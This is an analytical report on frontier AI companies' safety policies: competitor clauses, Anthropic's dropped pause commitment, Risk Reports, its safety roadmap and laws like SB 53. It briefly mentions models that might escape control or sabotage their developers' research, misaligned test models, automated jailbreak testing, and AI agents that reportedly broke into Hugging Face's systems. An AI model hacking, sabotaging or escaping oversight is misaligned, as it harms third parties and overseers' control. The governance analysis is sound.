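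- *Anthropic leads.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as that takes, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
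- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard for about what it cost the competitor, or less, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises leave out the situation that worries people most. If Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, the first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one rival is careless. The third might still require some effort, but not a delay. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

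Two later revisions affect these promises. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This statement of intent is reassuring, but it doesn't commit the company to anything definite. In July, Anthropic specified that a model does not cross the threshold for automated research if AI tools keep overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The first two promises depend on that threshold, so they would not apply in that case.

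The 2026 policy is stricter about procedure. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because the marginal risk it adds is small, the report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust previously only had a right to be consulted on policy changes, so it can now veto the use of this argument. It can do so only if someone first decides that the role was major. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve all other reports themselves.

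### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI put its competitor clause in section 4.3 of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

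1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause is slightly broader, because the rival only has to develop such a model, but it doesn't let OpenAI release a model without any safeguards.

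OpenAI's conditions are better than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has crossed a threshold, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that one was about to. OpenAI also promises to stay safer than the rival, which Anthropic did not. Because OpenAI kept its fixed 2021 baseline for biological weapons, a rival's release cannot lower a model's rating from High.

Section 4.2 of the same framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account, without any of the three conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

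Suppose OpenAI's staff find that experts can get around a new model's safeguards in about ten hours, and around those of a rival's model with the same abilities in one. The advisory group could decide under section 4.2 that ten hours is enough, because an attacker would use the rival's model instead. Since OpenAI never published a required level of safeguards, it would not have lowered one, and would have no reason to invoke section 4.3 or acknowledge anything.

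On a more charitable reading, OpenAI reviews other companies' safeguards because assessing risk requires knowing what else is available to attackers, and because the review may show that its own safeguards are too weak. OpenAI may also intend section 4.3 to govern every case in which a rival's conduct leads to weaker safeguards. But it did not write that down, though it could have done so by adding one sentence that extends the three conditions to section 4.2.

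OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties has a deployment rule that does not mention rivals. Under that rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, so rivals could influence this decision too.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
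|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival is at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic leads, all close rivals are careful, or one has a better safeguard |
| Effect | Anthropic may loosen its rules | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must aim for a higher standard |
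| Conditions | Consult governments; make the case publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk; lobby for regulation | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; stay safer than the rival | Clear or strong evidence about rivals |

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation than either company. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify what would trigger a change or promise to announce one. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry in 2026 on similar reasoning, but it also lists what it will do regardless of its rivals. Google DeepMind may be stricter in practice than its reservation suggests. When it introduced the framework's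 third edition, Google DeepMind (2025) said it continues to apply safeguards before its models reach the thresholds, as part of normal development.

Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. A model posed a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model could already do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model never reached the threshold, so it would not need an exception. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework but avoids this problem by using a 2021 baseline.

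### The case for looking at rivals

Anthropic gives the fullest argument for taking rivals into account. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The one that paused can no longer do safety research or influence how the technology develops. Others build the dangerous models anyway, so the pause may leave the world less safe.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. A rival without such monitoring could do with 100 chips what takes OpenAI about 120. A company can absorb that overhead for a while, but it would be harder to absorb several like it for years, and harder still to stop development altogether.

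But this argument works only if the rival is less careful, close enough behind to take the lead, and unlikely to slow down if the developer does. The developer that carries on must also do more good with its position than harm with its models. Each leading company can easily believe all of this about itself and its competitors, but they can't all be the most careful.

Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They also think a pause by a leading developer would be a credible warning, which could push others to act. In that case, the pause would do some good even if the developer lost ground.

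To deal with the problem, OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. It also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. So a leading developer can withstand at least a temporary pause, though this is little evidence of whether it could withstand one with no end date.

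### Ten developers with small shares of the risk

Judging each model only by the risk it adds can also obscure the total risk. Suppose ten developers each release a model, and each model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. Each developer can say that its share, a chance of 1 in 500, is negligible. Together the models add about 2 percentage points, or 1 in 50.

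The argument also gets easier to make as more developers join. The first developer raises the annual risk from zero to 0.2 percent, and everyone can see that it created the danger. The tenth raises the risk from 1.8 to 2 percent, an increase of only a ninth, and can point to nine others that did the same. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people, each developer adds the same 2,000 expected deaths a year.

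IAPS argued for absolute limits on risk, which avoid this problem, and thought that a government or industry body should ultimately standardise them. If society would accept a total of 1 percentage point of added risk, for example, ten equal developers could each add 0.1 points. No developer could set that limit alone, because it depends on how many others there are.

The marginal argument is sometimes correct, however, because risks don't always add up this way. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon needs only one model. If nine equally capable and poorly guarded models are already available, a tenth may add almost no risk, and one developer that improves its safeguards may prevent almost nothing unless the other nine improve theirs too.

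The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control or sabotage its developer's research. A rival's badly controlled model does not make another one safer, and each such model adds a separate chance of disaster. A competitor clause should therefore cover only misuse, if anything. Neither Anthropic in 2024 nor OpenAI in 2025 drew this distinction. OpenAI's clause covers AI that improves itself as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so only the clause's condition about overall risk would stop OpenAI from relaxing safeguards against a dangerous model of its own.

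### What it takes to stay above a rival

OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires little when the rival is very careless. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI's at 10 and a rival's at 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still meet the condition because they would be more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large drop, but it is weakest in this case. If attackers can already use a model that scores 2, few will bother with one that scores 3, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that moving from 10 to 3 would not meaningfully increase the risk of misuse. Both conditions get easier to meet as the rival's score falls. Only the public acknowledgement remains as demanding as before, and its effect depends on how customers, staff and governments react.

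The third condition still has some value. It stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, and if the rival later improved to 9, OpenAI would have to go above 9. But if several developers had the same clause, one careless company at 2 would allow all of them to fall to 3.

Safeguards also can't all be measured on a single scale. A developer might be better than its rival at refusing dangerous requests and worse at preventing theft of the model. OpenAI doesn't specify how it would weigh one safeguard against the other, and much of the information about a rival's security is secret.

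### Lowering to a rival's level and rising to it

Williams and Freund describe the difference between Anthropic's old and new clauses as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

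The same imaginary scale shows when this matters for two developers, neither of which has a clear lead. One starts at 10 and may drop to just above a careless rival. The other starts at 3 and must match its rivals if all of them are careful.

| What the developer knows about its two rivals | Starts at 10, may lower | Starts at 3, must match |
|---|---|---|
| Both score 9 | 10 | 9 |
| One scores 9 and the other 2 | 3, if it uses the clause | 3 |
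| It has no reliable information | 10 | 3 |

The two rules give nearly the same result when the developer knows what its rivals are doing. They differ most when it doesn't, which is probably the usual situation. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm a rival's conduct before lowering its safeguards, so they stay high while it is uncertain. Anthropic's 2026 appendix leaves safeguards where they are under uncertainty, because Anthropic has to raise them only if it has strong evidence. Anthropic's earlier rule for testing models, by contrast, favoured stronger safeguards when there was doubt.

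Promises to match can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers both start at 3 and promise to match each other, they keep their promises by staying at 3. They would also keep them if both moved to 9, but the promises don't require that. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each side would be willing to do the better thing if it were sure the other would too. Either one developer has to move first or an outsider has to require both to move.

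Anthropic's third promise helps with this, because a single competitor with a better safeguard is enough to trigger it. Suppose a rival builds a filter that stops twice as many attempts to get weapons advice. If Anthropic could build one for a similar cost, it would have to seriously try, even if every other company ignored the idea. Williams and Freund think this supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it. The promise works only if companies publish enough about their safeguards for others to recognise a better one.

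A developer could combine the better parts of both approaches. It could set a high initial standard, as OpenAI does, and allow an exception only for misuse, and only after an outside body confirms that a rival's conduct justifies it. It could also promise to adopt better safeguards when a rival develops them. None of the clauses described here does all of this.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

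No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by early December 2026. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses for safety while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI cannot use section 4.3, which exists to permit weaker safeguards, without saying so publicly. When its Astra model approached the Critical threshold in August, OpenAI instead announced that it was strengthening its safeguards and adjusting the pace of development. In September it said that the model had crossed the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

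This is good evidence that OpenAI has not used section 4.3, but it reveals little about section 4.2, because the Safety Advisory Group could have considered rivals' models in any of its decisions without anyone outside the company knowing. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, which gives it a chance to apply the three conditions to both sections.

Anthropic never publicly used its 2024 footnote either. When it decided that the situation the footnote covered had become likely enough to prepare for, it rewrote the policy so that it could go ahead without an exception. It could have kept its commitments and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

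## Turning a commitment into a recommendation in Anthropic's 2026 policy

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it gave up its pause commitment, the promise to stop training or deploying a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with that promise, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, omits it. Anthropic still lists the safeguards it thinks the most dangerous models need, but as recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

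### What Anthropic removed

Under version 2.2, if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model or, if the weak point was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any comparable or more capable model until its security was good enough.

Version 3.0 replaces these steps with a table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily, and the automation of research. The two columns nearly match for known weapons, because Anthropic already has the safeguards and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, but they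 differ more as the capabilities grow.

Anthropic also ended its system of escalating AI Safety Levels. It still uses labels such as ASL-3 for existing safeguards, but for future models it asks for a "strong argument" that the danger is contained instead of a list of controls. It had found such lists too rigid, which is plausible, since nobody in 2023 could know what would protect a model built in 2027. But the new standard is harder for outsiders to check than a list, because whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

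The old policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 drops the lower threshold and now defines the higher one as the ability to double the pace of progress.

Anthropic removed the lower threshold at an awkward time, when its models were close to reaching it. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. The removal mattered less than the timing suggests, though. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required a written case about the risk of misaligned goals, and Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every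 model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The new policy also calls for an analysis of sabotage well before a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic did lose an early warning level, and it says in version 3.0 that adding one again may be sensible.

### Security against theft by states

The clearest example of the change is protection against a government stealing a model's weights. Anthropic wanted, and still wants, this protection for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

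| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress | A model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Security standard | Strong enough to stop theft by states | Roughly the same, for every leading developer |
| Anthropic's own promise | Meet the standard before training or deploying such models | Complete research projects on extreme security |
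| If the standard is not met | Pause | Explain the gap in a public report |

The security standard has barely changed. Anthropic now describes it using a scale from the research organisation RAND, and asks for security "roughly in line with" the fourth of five levels. But Anthropic used to say that it would meet the standard itself, and the policy now says that "a frontier developer should" meet it. In the column for Anthropic itself, the policy still says "we will", but the promise is to explore unusual ways of reaching very high security, which Anthropic could do without ever meeting the standard.

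Suppose a model crosses the threshold in June, and Anthropic's engineers conclude that the company's security would stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold back until it closed the gap, unless it used the competitor footnote or amended the policy. Under version 3.0, it can continue as long as it describes the gap in its next report. It has to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful.

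When Anthropic announced the new version, it argued that a single company might find the strongest safeguards impossible. Its example was RAND's fifth security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states and which RAND considers "currently not possible". But Anthropic turned its commitment to the fourth level into a recommendation. The old policy said a higher standard might prove necessary, so the example is somewhat relevant, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have kept its commitment to the fourth level.

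Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, as Williams and Freund stress, and this matters to anyone worried about today's models. But the pause commitment was about models that did not exist yet.

### Risk Reports and outside review

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish much more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on all its public models, and on any model it uses only internally that poses significantly more risk. Including internal models is important because an AI system can sabotage research or be stolen without ever reaching a customer. For each danger, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It states whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendation for the whole industry, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Williams and Freund note that these reports go beyond the system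 cards that accompany new models because they assess the overall risk.

Anthropic can change the safeguards described in a Risk Report after publishing it. It says it will either keep its practices in line with the description or report any noteworthy departure, usually in a later report. It could therefore weaken a filter in April and tell the public in July, although it also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

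Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and also leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. When review is required, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements.

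However, outside reviewers usually see a report late. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve it before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week after that and have thirty days to comment, by which time Anthropic may have acted on its decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Outside scrutiny has still been more than a formality. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low.

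### The revisions from April to July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified that doubling the pace of progress meant twice the progress in what AI systems can do. Some readers had thought the threshold might cover AI that made researchers twice as productive. The policy now gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of that progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers working twice as fast would probably fall well short of this, because they would still need computers to run their experiments.

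By July a model could also meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had reached the threshold. This counts against reading the repeated narrowing as an attempt to avoid ever reaching it.

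Version 3.2, on April 29, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report, even if neither condition for a compulsory review applies. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. The Trust also receives regular briefings on new models, their test results and their safeguards. These changes make it harder for management to choose a friendly reviewer or avoid a review. But a review that the Trust requests may stay private, and the Trust still cannot block an ordinary Risk Report or a change to the policy.

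In May, with version 3.3, Anthropic changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to require more help from the model but a less damaging weapon. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold by *significantly helping* an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it has to *substitute for* one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon only has to be about as damaging as COVID-19. A model that gave experts useful advice on an exceptionally deadly weapon, without replacing a specialist, could have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold.

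Version 3.4, of July 8, weakened a check that Anthropic had relied on when it wrote version 3.0. Under that earlier version, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted reports, so that they could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now has to show the full text to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The restriction is reasonable, because the company was growing fast and some of the material would help an attacker, but fewer people can now tell what the public is missing. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising to disclose every redaction in the public version and to explain each one briefly where it can.

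### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic's other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to make them less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve them. It keeps a log of changes and preserves the old wording in *Previous goals*, so anyone can compare an original goal with its result.

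| Goal | First deadline | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1 | Met: two projects under way by April 2 |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Met on March 29, but Anthropic set no further goal |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | May 15 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Recorded as met on July 8 |
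| Build a way to check which model produced an output | September 30 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | October 1 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |

This is a respectable record, and the jailbreak goal is a good example of what a published target can achieve. Anthropic said in advance that it would judge success by comparison with the outsiders who earn rewards for defeating its filters. It then tried its automated system on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the human testers had taken weeks or months.

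The postponed project is harder to judge. Anthropic moved the deadline ten days before it was due because it wanted the same people to work on more immediate security improvements. When it declared the goal broadly achieved in October, it acknowledged that it had not concentrated on the physical security controls in the plan. Its view of isolated networks, which is relevant to the pause commitment, had also changed. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. This is far short of security against state attackers, but it suggests that at least part of that security was closer than Anthropic had thought.

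The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic published the document and tested its models against it, as promised. It had also planned to test its own arguments about alignment thoroughly, including on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, but says it did this less extensively than it intended. A separate check of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That is a fair reason to stop, though the check might still find something in future training data.

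Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after its deadline and did not replace it. As a result, the October Roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment. At the time, Anthropic still thought AI might automate its research as soon as early 2027, and hoped to have finished most of the Roadmap by then.

### The reasons for dropping the promise

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone.

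In biology, for example, tests have not settled how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

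This explains why the thresholds did not persuade other companies and governments to act, despite Anthropic's hopes, but it is a poor reason to drop the pause commitment. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and by its own account this worked at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's better reason is that later safeguards could cost so much that keeping the commitment would mean pausing for a long time while others went ahead.

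Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, made a broader case for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and in the comments below it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had always expected Anthropic to have to redesign the first policy, and he thought some of its requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also said that his earlier writing on conditional commitments had relied on them leading to regulation, and had suggested escape clauses in case careless developers pressed on. Political support for slowing AI had since fallen well short of his hopes. Without it, he saw more value in reports and reviews that a company would actually carry out than in a promise to stop while others continued.

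Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive, partly because Anthropic was being honest about what it could do on its own. A company that leaves a promise in place when it does not expect to honour it misleads everyone who plans around it, including governments that might otherwise have stepped in. Their argument is a good reason to prefer the new text to an insincere old one, but not to give Anthropic credit for the years when people believed the old one.

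### Whether it was ever a promise

Critics on LessWrong focused on those years. One commenter argued that a promise to pause was not a commitment if Anthropic could change it at any time: "That's not how commitments work." On this view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the moment came, a condition the policy never mentioned.

The argument would apply to every voluntary policy, since any company's board can rewrite one, yet such policies still affect what people do. For example, Anthropic built better filters for weapons questions to meet the ASL-3 standard. Having to hold a vote, publish the new text and face its critics makes it harder for a company to break even a revisable promise. That was enough to secure safeguards Anthropic could afford, but not to preserve a promise that might have required the company to stop.

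The evidence is mixed on how firmly Anthropic had presented the promise. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive called the policy "just a first attempt" and a prototype for regulation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in the LessWrong discussion that he had defended the policy for stating clearly when the company would pause, and that he had not claimed the text could never change.

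But the commenter who raised the objection also recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Employees had told this person to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepted that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He also said he could not recall encountering such assurances himself, and was surprised at how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what.

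When Anthropic reorganised the policy in October 2024, it wrote in its change log that it was making its approach more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers who expected the policy to change could still reasonably conclude that this commitment would remain. The competitor footnote in the same version allowed an exception, but Anthropic gave the commitment far more prominence. People therefore had good grounds for relying on it, and one commenter said that many had done so, even when making career decisions.

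Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly thinks Anthropic broke important promises and made it harder for other companies and governments to trust it, though he thanks it for saying so in advance. In a second post, he concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about which models it will release, because it promises a good argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is good. This is slightly overstated, since the company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and, in some situations, to delay. But it is nearly true of a model at the research threshold when a careless rival is level with Anthropic.

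A reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start, given what Anthropic was trying to do. The reader thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. That seems fair, because someone who promises too much may have to break the promise but still owes something to those who believed it.

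### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

The dispute resumed in October 2026, after someone leaked an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, posted nine complaints on X, including Anthropic's huge spending on computing power and how fast it was automating its own research. The fifth was that version 3.0 had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control.

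Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports the one closest to Calvin's complaint. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, then its most capable, in February, but didn't make them generally available until June because it was building stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better, but according to Mowshowitz he defended the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

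The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model even when that means a real sacrifice. No rule required it, since neither version of the policy has a threshold for cyberattacks. In November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei can fairly say that a company's conduct matters more than its wording. But Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic has *bound* itself to do, and a record of careful leadership does not resolve it, because the pause commitment was meant for a time when the leadership was under more pressure or less careful.

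### Whether an open withdrawal is hollowing

Anthropic wrote that it could instead have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Doing so would also have hollowed out the pause commitment, which would have stayed at the front of the document but never required a pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced what it was dropping, and Karnofsky publicly took much of the responsibility and argued with critics. The company had been less forthcoming in 2025 about changing its promise to define ASL-4 early. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight that change, which readers could find only in a marked-up document linked from the page.

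So Anthropic openly repealed the pause commitment instead of keeping it as empty wording. But the Responsible Scaling Policy kept its name and version numbering while allowing Anthropic to train and deploy models that the old text would have held back. Risk Reports and outside reviews give the public more information than before, but they have less force than the pause commitment because neither can stop Anthropic from training or deploying a model. By this report's test, Anthropic hollowed out the policy, though it did so openly.

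The openness is useful because legislators now know they cannot count on Anthropic to stop by itself, and employees can decide whether they still want to work there. If the company had quietly weakened ASL-4, both groups might have kept relying on a protection that no longer existed.

Anthropic could also have made the promise harder to withdraw without making it permanent. It could have required the Trust's consent for any change that weakened the policy, or delayed such changes by six months so that none could take effect just as a model approached a threshold. It did neither in 2023, and version 3.4 still lets the board amend the policy after merely consulting the Trust. The board can therefore withdraw the promise to publish Risk Reports as easily as it withdrew the promise to pause, except where a law now requires something similar.

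## Laws that make companies follow and explain their own safety frameworks

A developer's board can vote to drop a voluntary promise, but it has less freedom to do so when the promise is also in a document the company is legally required to follow. California was the first state to require such a document. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to help design a replacement. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which was the first state bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice with many of the same duties. All of them leave developers to write most of the rules themselves.

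### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large developers", the covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Since January 1, 2026, the act has required each large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection against theft and the risks of using models internally. The act doesn't set any thresholds or require any particular safeguard.

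The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary covering its risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't see them.

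Only the California Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. Grounds include failing to publish a required document, failing to follow the company's own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

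The duty to comply makes it riskier for companies to neglect their commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman reported that OpenAI never carried out the independent audits it promised in 2023, a failure that could only embarrass the company at the time. A large developer that put the same promise in its SB 53 framework and then ignored it would break the law. It could avoid this by deleting the promise and explaining why, so the act discourages what Mahoney and Thelen call drift but still allows displacement.

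The act also rules out one argument for competitor clauses. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't discount the help its model gives with weapons because a rival's model gives the same help. Anthropic took this position in 2023 and loosened it a year later.

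Lawmakers removed several stronger provisions before passing the bill. A version before the California Assembly would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took internal-use assessments out of public view. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

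Without audits, the state relies heavily on reports from companies and their staff, and the reporting rules are narrow. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the incident fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

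### Deleting a safeguard requirement

Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model above the computing threshold. Its SB 53 framework says it will not release a model at the High cyber threshold until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards block at least 95 of 100 test attacks. On June 1, Halden's board deletes that sentence. On June 8, the company releases a model whose safeguards block 88 of 100.

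Halden must publish the revised framework and a justification by July 1, but its summary of the model's risk assessments is due on June 8, the day of release. Readers could therefore learn that Halden had tested the model three weeks before they learn that it had stopped requiring the model to pass those tests.

The act doesn't specify whether Halden may rely on the new text before publishing it. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website, in which case the June 8 release broke the old rule. Halden would reply that a 30-day period makes sense only if changes can take effect before they are published. A cautious company would avoid the dispute by publishing the new text before the release, which would take very little effort.

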